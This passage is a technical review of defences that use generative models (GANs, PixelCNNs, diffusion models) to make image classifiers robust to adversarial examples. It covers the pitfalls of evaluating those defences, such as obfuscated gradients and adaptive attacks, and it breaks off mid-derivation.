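# Using features or checkpoints of generative models to defend classifiers against adversarial examples

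## What are these defences, and what do they defend against?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture, scores each class on a fixed list, and answers with the highest-scoring class. These networks are very accurate on ordinary photographs, yet they fail on photographs that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such an altered picture an adversarial example. They have proposed many defences, and one family of these uses generative models, which are networks that learn from a collection of images how to produce new ones. Usually the defender uses only the images that the generative model produces, but some defences use the network's intermediate activations (its features) or its weights as saved at some point in training (a checkpoint).

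### The attacker and the budget

A classifier $f$ takes an image $x$ whose correct class is $y$. An adversarial example is an image $x+\delta$ that $f$ assigns to a class other than $y$, where the change $\delta$ stays within a stated limit called the perturbation budget. Without this limit, an attacker could change the correct class itself, for example by replacing a cat in the image with a dog.

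Most work measures the change by the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets the limit at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes) and its hundred-class sibling CIFAR-100, and at 4/255 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes. Colour values in a digital image run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every red, green and blue value by up to eight levels. The other common measure, the $\ell_2$ norm, limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which can be concentrated in a few pixels or spread over many. These limits are small enough that the right answer should stay the same. A classifier that resists every change within them can still fail on a rotated or recoloured picture.

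The standard attacker is a white-box attacker, defined in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) as one who knows the architecture, the weights and the full details of the defence. If the defence makes random choices while classifying, the attacker knows their distribution but not their outcomes in advance. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the answers. The white-box assumption suits defences that build on publicly released generative models, because anyone can download those models' weights.

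Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy, strictly defined, is the share it gets right whatever allowed change the attacker makes. Nobody can compute this exactly for a network of useful size, and the problem is NP-hard even for a single-layer network. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the classifier still gets right, which gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. A reported robust accuracy of 60% means that this particular attack failed on 60% of the images, and a better attack could only lower the figure.

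### Making adversarial examples, and training on them

The workhorse attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Training a network means computing how the loss changes with each weight and adjusting the weights to lower it. PGD turns the same machinery around: it holds the weights still and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each step is

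$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{k} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^k$ is the image after $k$ steps, and $\theta$ is the classifier's weights. The loss $L$ grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct class $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry per pixel value, which measures how the loss would respond to a slight increase in that value. Taking the sign keeps only the direction, up or down, and $\eta$ is the step size. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel value outside the budget back to its edge. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026), for example, uses ten steps of size 2/255 within a budget of 8/255 when training on CIFAR-10. Four steps in the same direction use up the whole budget, which leaves six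 for correcting the direction.

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues pose it as a min-max problem, which for a training set of $N$ labelled images reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\ L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

In the inner maximisation, the attacker finds, for each image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, the allowed change $\delta_i$ that increases the loss most. In the outer minimisation, the defender chooses weights that keep the average of these worst-case losses low. In practice, training approximates the inner problem with a few PGD steps, then updates the weights on the altered images as if they were ordinary training data.

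Whether this gives real protection depends on whether PGD comes close to the true inner maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that a network which withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. This was too optimistic about PGD as a test, but adversarial training itself has held up well. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) attacked the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues with stronger methods, and the network's robust accuracy fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%.

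However, adversarial training takes a lot of computation, since ten PGD steps add ten gradient computations before every weight update. It also lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 98 robust CIFAR-10 models published between 2018 and 2024, nearly all adversarially trained, and found an average clean accuracy of 87.49% and an average robust accuracy of 53.44% at the 8/255 budget. The most robust model reached 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy. Undefended networks of the same or a similar architecture scored 7.59 points higher on clean images on average. These drawbacks make other sources of robustness attractive, and a ready-made generative model is an obvious candidate.

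### Why a test can overstate robustness

An attack can fail because the classifier is robust, or because the attack is bad. From the outside the two look the same.

Croce and Hein traced some of the failures of PGD to its fixed step size and some to its usual loss, the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. If a network is extremely confident, $p_y$ is so close to 1 that the gradient is rounded to zero, which gives the attack no direction to move in. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant has this effect without changing any of its decisions. One CIFAR-10 model in their tests had an accuracy of 81.30% on clean images, 79.67% under a gradient attack on the cross-entropy, and 40.22% once they added other attacks.

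Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that set their step size automatically. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that doesn't change when the classifier's scores are rescaled. The third looks for the smallest change to the image that flips the classifier's decision. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight.

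RobustBench is the public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers that have zero gradients almost everywhere, make random choices at test time or run an optimisation loop for each input. In their experience, such designs mostly make gradient attacks harder to run without making the classifier much more robust, and no standard test for them is reliable. Many defences that run a generative model on the incoming image fall into at least one of these categories, so their published numbers come from tests set up by the people who proposed the defences.

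Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call the underlying problem obfuscated gradients. They describe three ways a defence can spoil the gradient an attacker needs. A step with no useful derivative, such as rounding pixel values, shatters it. Random choices make it vary from one run to the next. Long chains of computation, where each network's output feeds the next, make it vanish or explode. They examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness, and found that seven relied on one of these effects. They broke six of the seven completely and one in part. Two of the seven, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, cleaned the image with a generative model before classifying it.

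For shattered gradients the attacker can run the real defence forwards and substitute a smooth approximation when computing the gradient backwards. For random choices the tool is expectation over transformation, or EOT. It comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, who wanted physical objects that would fool a classifier from any angle, and who 3D-printed a turtle that a standard network labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. Against a randomised defence the idea is to attack the average. Write $L_r(x, y)$ for the loss when the classifier's random draw is $r$. The averaged gradient is

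$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\nabla_x L_{r_1}(x, y) + \cdots + \nabla_x L_{r_n}(x, y)\right)$$

In expectation over transformation (EOT), the attacker draws the randomness $n$ times, computes a gradient for each draw, averages the gradients and takes an ordinary PGD step along the average. Croce and Hein used EOT with 20 gradients per step against three randomised CIFAR-10 models. Robust accuracy was 5.9 points below the published figure for one model and more than 20 points below for the other two, one of which dropped from 52.8% to 26.3%. For a classifier that adds noise to its input before computing diffusion features, robust accuracy measured without EOT is therefore unreliable. An experimenter can also avoid the problem by fixing the noise in advance, which makes the classifier deterministic, as Huang and colleagues do when they probe diffusion features.

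Is there a quick check for obfuscated gradients? Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list five warning signs:

- a one-step attack beats a many-step attack
- a black-box attack beats a white-box attack
- an attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients miss
- a larger budget does not help the attacker

Later authors treated a clean result on this list as proof that a defence's robustness was real. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that a clean result does not prove this, particularly for defences that inject noise, because the five signs do not cover every case.

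An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence under test, and it is easy to design badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used existing techniques to substantially reduce the accuracy of each of thirteen defences from leading conferences. Almost all of these defences had come with an adaptive evaluation, but a common fault was that the defenders had reused an attack that broke an older defence without reworking it for their own. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate this kind of testing. One of their techniques is relevant to defences that rely on features, because it targets the features themselves. The attacker picks an image of another class and searches for a small change to $x$ that makes its inner-layer features match those of that image.

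### Three types of generative model

A generative model estimates the distribution its training images came from and draws new images from that estimate. Types of generative model differ in how they do this, and therefore in what a defender can extract from them.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks. The generator turns a vector of random numbers into an image. The discriminator takes an image and outputs a score for whether it came from the training data or the generator. Both train at the same time, each against the current state of the other. Bauer and Bindschaedler (2021) note in *Generative Models for Security* that training stalls if either network gets far ahead. A GAN gives no probability for a given image, but the discriminator is already a kind of classifier with its own features.

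A normalising flow is an invertible network. It maps each image to a vector of the same size, and training pushes these vectors towards a simple distribution such as a Gaussian. Running the network backwards on a random vector produces a new image. Because the map is invertible, a change-of-variables formula gives the exact probability density of any image, which GANs cannot do.

Diffusion models, the most important type here, learn to remove noise. Training starts from a real image $x_0$ and mixes in Gaussian noise:

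$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,e, \qquad e \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The timestep $t$ sets the noise level. The number $a_t$ starts near 1, where the picture is almost clean, and falls towards 0, where it is almost all noise. At $a_t = 0.99$, the formula multiplies the picture by about 0.995 and the noise by 0.1, so a person would still recognise the subject at once. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict the noise $e$. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time until the picture is clean.

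Reading out features takes only one pass through the denoising network. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) noise an image once to a chosen timestep, using the formula above, and feed it to the network. The network is a U-Net, in which one series of blocks shrinks the image to a coarse grid with many channels and a second series expands it back to full size. They ignore the final output, the noise prediction, and record the activations that leave one chosen block. They then average these activations over spatial positions to get one vector per image.

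How useful the features are for classification depends a lot on the block and noise level. The most useful ones tend to come from near the middle of the network, at a noise level low enough to leave the object visible. For CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues use features from the bottleneck, the coarsest point of the U-Net, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. For ImageNet, their diffusion model is a transformer with no bottleneck, and they use features from its fourteenth layer at $t = 0.8$. In that model, $t = 1$ means a *clean* image, the reverse of the formula above, so timesteps from different papers cannot be compared directly.

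### What a defender can take from a generative model

A defender can take four things: generated images, likelihoods, features or weights.

Generated images can serve as extra training data. The strongest such method, DM-AT, runs adversarial training on millions of images from a diffusion model. Another defence, purification, uses the generative model at test time to replace the incoming image with a similar generated one, in the hope of removing the attacker's change. Generative classifiers use likelihoods to measure how well a model of each class accounts for the image, then pick the class whose model fits best.

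A defender can use a generative model's features or weights in three ways. The simplest is to freeze the generative network and train only a small classifier on its features. If that classifier is a single linear layer, it is called a linear probe. The second is fine-tuning, in which the defender copies the weights, or the part of the network up to the chosen block, adds a classification layer and continues training the whole network, with or without adversarial examples. Here the generative model serves only as a starting point. The third is to train a separate classifier of any design, with an added loss term that rewards it for producing features similar to those of the frozen generative model. Diffusion representation alignment (DRA), the method of Huang and colleagues, works this way.

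| Taken from the model | Use | Does the generative network run at test time? |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images | Extra training data | No |
| Generated images | Replacement for the incoming image (purification) | Yes, often for many steps |
| Likelihoods | Comparison between classes | Yes, usually for every class |
| Features | Input to a classifier on the frozen network | Yes, for one pass |
| Weights | Starting point for fine-tuning | Yes, in part, with altered weights |
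| Features | Training target for a separate classifier | No |

How far to trust a reported number depends on the last column. If the generative network has no role after training, the defended model is an ordinary deterministic classifier, and AutoAttack is a fair test of it. If the network runs at test time, the attacker has to compute gradients through it, and any fresh noise or repeated denoising brings back the problems of obfuscated gradients.

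### Three meanings of "stage"

Papers on diffusion models speak of early and late stages in three senses that are easy to confuse.

A checkpoint is the set of weights a network has at one point in training, say after 50,000 updates, and a later checkpoint of the same run is in effect a different network. The word is also used for the finished weights that a laboratory releases. A noise level is the amount of noise the experimenter adds to a photograph before passing it through the network, whose weights stay fixed. A generation step is one iteration of the sampling loop, in which the network works on its own half-finished output rather than a photograph.

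Training checkpoints and noise levels are easy to confuse, since generation runs through the noise levels from high to low and the letter $t$ commonly labels both, but they are separate choices. For example, one can save a network a tenth of the way through its training, give it a lightly noised photograph and read its features without generating anything. Yagoda and colleagues compare timesteps, meaning noise levels, on one finished set of weights and find that the choice of timestep affects robustness more than the choice of block does. That comparison does not test whether an earlier checkpoint would give more robust features.

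## How did earlier defences use generative models, and how did they fare?

Most generative-model defences before 2025 assumed that adversarial examples are improbable images. A classifier trains on ordinary photographs, so it may well misclassify an image that an attacker has moved outside the region of pixel space where such photographs lie. A generative model estimates where that region is, so a defender could use it to detect the displaced image or move it back. Many papers that make this off-distribution argument call adversarial examples "off-manifold", where the manifold is the thin region of pixel space that natural images occupy.

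### PixelDefend: searching for a more probable image

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, tested the argument with a PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each pixel value from the ones before it, row by row. Multiplying the predictions gives the probability of the whole image:

$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Song and colleagues trained the PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images, then attacked a ResNet (a standard convolutional classifier) by four methods at a budget of 8/255. The PixelCNN assigned systematically lower probabilities to the attacked images than to clean ones, although it was trained without any information about the attacks or the ResNet. To detect attacks, they ranked each incoming image by probability among the training images. If $T$ of the $N$ training images are no more probable than the new one, its p-value is $(T+1)/(N+1)$, and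 a value near zero marks the image as suspicious.

In the same experiment, random noise as large as the attacker's changes also pushed images out of the distribution, yet the ResNet still classified 87% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 92% of the clean images and none of those altered by the strongest attack. This result fits the argument badly, because it shows that an image can be improbable without being adversarial. Something else must explain why the attacker's particular changes do so much damage, and Song and colleagues attribute the damage to a bias that many neural networks share.

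For the defence itself, they looked for the most probable image $x^*$ near the input:

$$\max_{x^*} p(x^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x^* - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon_{\text{defend}}$$

Solving this exactly takes too much computation, and a standard gradient-based optimiser usually made the images less probable. PixelDefend instead uses a greedy search. It goes through the pixel values in order and replaces each with a value within $\epsilon_{\text{defend}}$ of the original, choosing the one to which the PixelCNN assigns the highest probability given the replacements so far. An unmodified classifier then labels the cleaned image. For CIFAR-10, $\epsilon_{\text{defend}}$ was 16 levels, deliberately larger than the attacker's limit of eight.

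In the reported results, PixelDefend raised a plain ResNet's accuracy under the strongest attack at 8/255 from 0% to 46%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 92% to 85%. Combined with a network adversarially trained on a simple one-step attack, PixelDefend reached 70%, compared with 32% for the best defence tested without purification.

However, those attacks targeted only the classifier, not the purifier. Song and colleagues also tried to attack the two together by differentiating through the whole greedy search. The chain of computation was so long that the gradients vanished, and after about ten hours on 100 images the attack returned them unchanged. They took this as evidence that adversarial examples for the combined system are hard to find.

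Athalye and colleagues got round the problem with the forwards-and-backwards substitution described earlier, which they named BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). Tramèr and colleagues note that the identity function is often a good enough substitute for a step that only cleans an image, so the attacker computes the gradient as if the purifier did nothing. With BPDA, Athalye and colleagues cut the accuracy of a PixelDefend-protected classifier to 9% at the same budget. They also found that PixelDefend did not make an adversarially trained network more robust.

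This result does not refute the off-distribution argument, because an attack can succeed here when the greedy search leaves part of the attacker's change in place, whatever the probability of the final image. The test was inadequate because an attack that returns the original image does not test the defence.

### Defense-GAN: projecting onto a generator's range

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, replaced probability with a stricter criterion. The set of all images $G(z)$ that a GAN's generator $G$ can produce from vectors $z$ is its range. Defense-GAN assumes that natural images lie close to the range and that the attacker's changes lead away from it. Given an input $x$, it solves

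$$z^* = \arg\min_z \lVert G(z) - x \rVert_2^2$$

and gives the classifier $G(z^*)$ in place of $x$. The minimisation has many local minima, so the defence runs 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starting vectors and keeps the best result. Too many steps do harm, because the descent then begins to reproduce the attacker's noise as well.

Samangouei and colleagues tested four classifiers on MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Under three white-box attacks, the classifiers' accuracy was between 1.7% and 33.1% without the defence and between 91.6% and 98.9% with it. Accuracy was lower on Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothes in the same format.

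They considered the descent loop a strength because an attacker would have to carry gradients back through every step. With 25 steps, one classifier kept 94.7% accuracy under a one-step white-box attack, and with 200 steps it kept 98.8%. But their results already contained a warning sign of obfuscated gradients, because the attacker did worse with full knowledge of the defence than with none. Without that knowledge, the same one-step attack, computed on a substitute network, reduced that classifier's accuracy to 93.1% or 91.4%, depending on the substitute.

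### Adversarial examples inside the range

Athalye and colleagues showed that Defense-GAN would be insecure even if it always found the closest image in the generator's range. They searched over $z$, rather than over pixels, for an image $G(z)$ that was close to $x$ and that the classifier got wrong. Such an image is already in the range, so a perfect projection returns it unchanged and the classifier still gets it wrong. The attack succeeded on every digit they tried, with an average change only 1.46 times as large as that needed to fool an undefended classifier.

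The real Defense-GAN withstood this attack because it projects badly. Its gradient descent usually finds a vector near the attacker's $z$ rather than $z$ itself, and the slightly different image that results often doesn't fool the classifier. Using BPDA, Athalye and colleagues could lower its accuracy only to 55%, so they counted Defense-GAN as partly broken.

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, finished the job in a 2019 revision of their paper. They too searched the generator's range, but they looked for images that would still fool the classifier after an imprecise projection. For an image $x$ with label $y$, their attack solves

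$$\max_z\ \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[L\left(C\left(G(z) + \sigma\frac{\tau}{\lVert\tau\rVert_2}\right), y\right)\right] \quad \text{subject to } G(z) \text{ staying close to } x$$

where $C$ is the classifier, $\tau$ is Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ sets the size of the disturbance. The average over $\tau$ is an application of EOT. It makes the attack favour a whole neighbourhood of misclassified images, so that it matters little where in the neighbourhood the descent ends up. Within the distortion limit that Athalye and colleagues had used, Defense-GAN's accuracy on the MNIST test set fell to 3%. With the original paper's own settings for the descent, it fell to 5%.

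Defense-GAN therefore failed in both ways. The paper's own attacks were too weak, and the defence's principle was wrong because a classifier can err on images inside the generator's range. That range also includes improbable images, made from vectors $z$ that random sampling would almost never draw. Defense-GAN doesn't weigh the probability of $z$. Doing so would rule out some of these images, but the small distortions in the attacks give little reason to think that it would have been enough.

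Jalal and colleagues then used the generator for adversarial training. Their attack searches for two vectors $z$ and $z'$ whose images are nearly identical but get very different classifier outputs, and training penalises that difference. On MNIST, at an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.5, this classifier kept 96.26% accuracy under PGD, against 91.88% for the best earlier method. At a budget of 2.5, it lost about one point, while the earlier method lost 22. Jalal and colleagues read this as a strength, but it could also mean that PGD was not finding good gradients. They report no other attack on the trained classifier. The method also depends on a generator that covers the data well, which is much easier to achieve for handwritten digits than for photographs.

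### Deep Bayes: letting the generative model classify

In PixelDefend and Defense-GAN the generative model and the classifier are separate networks that have learned different features. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, saw this as the weakness. A separate generator cannot notice that the classifier is wrong about a perfectly plausible image. They proposed to drop the ordinary classifier and compare how well each class explains the input, using Bayes' rule:

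$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_c p(x \mid c)\,p(c)}$$

To get a cat classified as a dog, the attacker now has to make the image more probable as a dog than as a cat. If small changes only move an image away from all the classes, they should rarely achieve this. So if the off-distribution argument is right, a good generative classifier should be robust.

Li and colleagues' version, the deep Bayes classifier, estimates the class likelihoods with a variational autoencoder. This generative model has an encoder that compresses an image into a short random vector and a decoder that reconstructs the image from that vector. Their most robust variant, GBZ, has a second decoder that predicts the label from the same vector. At test time the classifier draws ten random vectors per class and combines the resulting scores.

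This worked on MNIST, where all variants had clean accuracy above 98%, but not on CIFAR-10, where the fully generative versions tested stayed below 50% on clean images. Li and colleagues therefore ran one set of tests on a simpler task, telling aeroplanes from frogs. GBZ kept 83.9% accuracy on this task under PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.05, about 13/255.

For the full ten classes, they switched from modelling the distribution of pixels to modelling the distribution of activations inside VGG16, an ordinary pre-trained classifier with 93.59% test accuracy. This raised clean accuracy to around 90%, and the combined system withstood their attacks much better than VGG16 alone. Activations from the ninth convolutional layer gave more robustness than those from a later, fully connected layer. This arrangement is the reverse of a classifier on diffusion features, because the features come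 from a discriminative network and the generative model is applied to them.

Li and colleagues checked for obfuscated gradients. Black-box attacks did worse than white-box ones, as expected when gradients are informative, so the researchers concluded that misleading gradients were unlikely to explain the robustness.

Tramèr and colleagues included this paper among their thirteen re-evaluations and tested the GBZ classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the original code and weights. One suspicious sign was that even very large perturbations, such as 25/255 on CIFAR-10, had not reduced accuracy to zero in the original tests. Another was that random perturbations, chosen without gradients, reduced accuracy on MNIST to below 50% after a few thousand tries per image. The classifier's random draws made its scores so noisy that it misclassified even an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time, so an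 attacker could keep submitting the same image until the classifier got it wrong.

The score is the sum of four terms: one for how well the decoder reconstructs the image, one for how well the second decoder predicts the label, and two for the probability of the random vector. Tramèr and colleagues then found that only the label term differed much between classes, so they used PGD to attack that term alone. They also increased the number of random draws to 100 to make the gradient less noisy. The attack reduced accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, with perturbation limits of 0.3 and 8/255 respectively.

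The reconstruction term, which measures whether the image looks like a member of the class, hardly affected the decision. In practice the classifier relied on a network that predicts labels from a compressed vector, much as a discriminative classifier does. So the experiment did not properly test the off-distribution argument, and the early robustness figures reflect a loss with too many terms for a standard attack to optimise.

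The CIFAR-10 version had a simpler flaw, which was that small changes to an image could make the VGG16 activations fed to the generative model resemble those of another class. Tramèr and colleagues exploited this with their feature-matching attack, which succeeded every time and also evaded the detector that Li and colleagues had added for unusual outputs. No classifier that relies only on such easily altered features can recover the correct class.

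Later generative classifiers returned to adversarial training. *Generative Robust Classification* (2022) trains its model of each class on adversarial examples and reports clean and robust accuracy comparable to that of an ordinary adversarially trained classifier of similar capacity. Its generative form has other benefits, such as more interpretable decisions, but there is little sign that it itself adds robustness at the usual perturbation budgets.

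### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion models revived purification because they model photographs far better than the GANs of 2018 and are already trained to remove noise. DiffPure (Nie and colleagues, 2022) adds a chosen amount of Gaussian noise to the incoming image, runs the diffusion model's denoising steps to recover a clean image, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The added noise is meant to mask the attacker's change. *Robust Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2024) notes that more noise destroys more of the attacker's change but also more of the picture's content, so the model may produce a realistic image of something else.

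DiffPure makes random choices and has a long chain of computation, two of the properties that spoil gradients. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, attacked it with the exact gradient and a well-chosen step size. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its robust accuracy fell from 71.29% to 44.53%. For $\ell_2$ changes of size 0.5, it fell only from 80.60% to 75.59%. Because attacks on diffusion models take so much compute, Nie and colleagues started the practice of testing on 512 random images. With that sample size, a figure near 50% has a standard error of about two points, far smaller than the 27-point fall at 8/255.

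DiffPure fared better than its predecessors, with 44.53% accuracy under attack compared with PixelDefend's 9%. But Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network achieves about the same accuracy under AutoAttack, and it needs no diffusion model at test time.

Chen and colleagues observed that the attack could not make the diffusion model output an image of a different class. The purified image still showed the right object, but it fooled the classifier because some of the attacker's change survived purification and the classifier itself was no more robust than before. Better generative models do not automatically remove this weakness in the off-distribution argument, because an image can be plausible under a diffusion model and to a person and still be misclassified.

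Lin and colleagues conclude instead that the denoising process itself needs protection. They guide each denoising step with a second classifier, which they train to give similar outputs for a clean image and its adversarial version. The diffusion model stays frozen, which avoids the prohibitive amount of compute needed to train it adversarially. They report better accuracy and robustness than earlier purification methods, including under PGD with EOT. But part of the robustness comes from a network trained on adversarial examples, as it does in the later generative classifiers.

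### A diffusion model as the classifier

Chen and colleagues went further and removed the fragile classifier. Their Robust Diffusion Classifier follows the same Bayesian plan as deep Bayes, with a diffusion model to estimate the likelihoods. A class-conditional diffusion model receives a label $y$ along with the noised image $x_t$ and predicts the noise $e$. If the label is right, the prediction should be better. Assuming that all classes are equally common, the classifier computes

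$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(-\mathbb{E}_{e,t}\left[w_t \lVert \hat{e}(x_t, t, y) - e \rVert_2^2\right]\right)}{\sum_{c} \exp\left(-\mathbb{E}_{e,t}\left[w_t \lVert \hat{e}(x_t, t, c) - e \rVert_2^2\right]\right)}$$

where $\hat{e}$ is the network's prediction and $w_t$ weights the noise levels. The formula is exact only if the prediction error matches the true log-likelihood, which it merely bounds.

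Chen and colleagues derived the classifier that an optimal diffusion model would give, and measured 100% robust accuracy for it under AutoAttack. This supports the idea less than the figure suggests, because the optimal model minimises its error over both the training and test images, so in effect it has stored every clean test image with its label. It classifies an input by its closeness to stored images, and an adversarial example lies very close to its original. The result shows that perfect knowledge of the test set would be enough for robustness, but it is little evidence about how a model that has to generalise to new photographs would perform.

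The trained model was far from this ideal. Used as a plain diffusion classifier, it had a robust accuracy of 35.94% at 8/255, lower than DiffPure's after the re-attack. Its prediction errors on adversarial examples were much larger than the optimal model's. So the attacker's changes were moving images to regions where the diffusion model's estimates were poor, and a generative classifier is vulnerable there too.

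To fix this, Chen and colleagues purify the image before classifying it. They adjust it within a small limit to lower the diffusion model's prediction error, without using a label, which raises a lower bound on the image's likelihood. This is the same optimisation problem as in PixelDefend, solved here by gradient steps on a better model. Purification raised robust accuracy to 75.67%, 4.77 points above the best adversarially trained model in their comparison. The gain was over 30 points on kinds of attack that the adversarially trained models had not been trained on. This second result is the best argument for the approach, because adversarial training tends to protect against the changes used in training and few others.

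Chen and colleagues tested their defence more thoroughly than PixelDefend and DiffPure were first tested, which is some reason to trust the 75.67% more. They fed exact and BPDA gradients into AutoAttack's update rules, and they found that the gradients varied very little between runs. Still, the classifier makes random choices and runs an optimisation loop on every input, so it falls under RobustBench's exclusions, and the figure comes from the team that designed the defence. It is also almost level with the 75.28% of the most robust model in Bunzel's collection, which runs as an ordinary classifier at test time.

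This defence takes a lot of computation at test time. Each purification step needs a forward and a backward pass through the diffusion model. Classification then needs a noise prediction for every class at every noise level used in the average. With ten classes and 100 noise levels, that is 1,000 passes for one small image. Chen and colleagues changed the network's last layer so that a single pass predicts the noise for all classes, which would reduce the 1,000 passes to 100. An adversarially trained classifier needs only one pass through a usually smaller network, whether a defender or an attacker is running it.

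## Why might a generative model's features resist adversarial perturbations?

The usual reason to expect robust features from a diffusion model is that it is trained to recover images from noisy copies, so it must rely on content that survives noise. Adversarial perturbations are also a kind of noise, but the argument, which works for random noise, is much weaker for them because an attacker chooses every pixel change to push the classifier's decision in the same direction.

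### What denoising rewards

A diffusion model that predicts the noise is in effect predicting the clean image, since anyone who knows the noise can subtract it. The training loss is a squared error, and the prediction that minimises it is an average:

$$\hat{x}(x_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[x_0 \mid x_t\right]$$

This is the mean of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy image $x_t$, weighted by their probability. Suppose $x_t$ shows a dog on grass. The candidate images differ in their individual blades of grass, which average out to a green blur, but nearly all of them have the same dog in the same place. To predict the average well, the network has to identify what the candidates have in common, and features that help with this should also help to recognise the dog.

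Noise also hides fine detail before large shapes, because Gaussian noise is equally strong at every scale while most of the variation in photographs lies in broad areas of light and colour. Ordinary classifiers are often sensitive to fine detail that people barely notice, so a network that has learned to work without that detail might be harder to fool.

A more formal version of the argument comes from You, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Pretrained Features*, who trained an encoder $f$ and a decoder $g$ together to remove Gaussian noise. Training minimises a distance $D$ between $g(f(x+\sigma e))$ and the clean image $x$, where $e$ is the noise and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Suppose that some second decoder $g'$ could recover a clean image from its features, so that $g'(f(x)) \approx x$. Then the loss is roughly

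$$D\left(g(f(x+\sigma e)),\ g'(f(x))\right)$$

You et al. interpret this as a distance between the features of the noisy image and those of the clean one, which would mean that training makes the features "noise-invariant". The formula doesn't quite establish that, because two different decoders can turn different features into the same image. The assumption about $g'$ also gives a reason to expect the features to be sensitive to attacks. If they hold enough information to recover any image accurately, they must also reflect small changes to it, including the attacker's.

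### Why a little noise gives the best features

Researchers who train probes on diffusion features repeatedly find that accuracy is highest when they add some noise to the image, and lower when they add none or a lot. To explain this, *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling* (Li, Zhang et al., 2025) analyses a simplified setting in which the best possible denoiser can be calculated exactly.

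In this world each of $K$ classes has its own small set of directions in pixel space. An image of a given class has a large random component along the directions of its own class, which is the class signal. It also has a small component, of relative size $\delta$, along the directions of the other classes. This stands for background and fine detail. When the denoiser is sure of the class, it multiplies the class signal by $1/(1+\sigma^2)$ and the detail by $\delta^2/(\delta^2+\sigma^2)$. With $\delta = 0.2$, a value from their synthetic experiments, the formulas give:

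| Noise $\sigma$ | Class signal kept | Detail kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 14% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 4% |

Noise therefore makes the denoiser discard detail much faster than class signal. If this were the whole story, more noise would always be better, but the denoiser also has to estimate the class from the noisy image. It gives each class a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Let $w^+$ be the average weight on the correct class and $w^-$ the average weight on a wrong one. Li, Zhang and colleagues measure feature quality by a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the energy of the features along the correct class's directions divided by the energy of the rest, and derive the approximation

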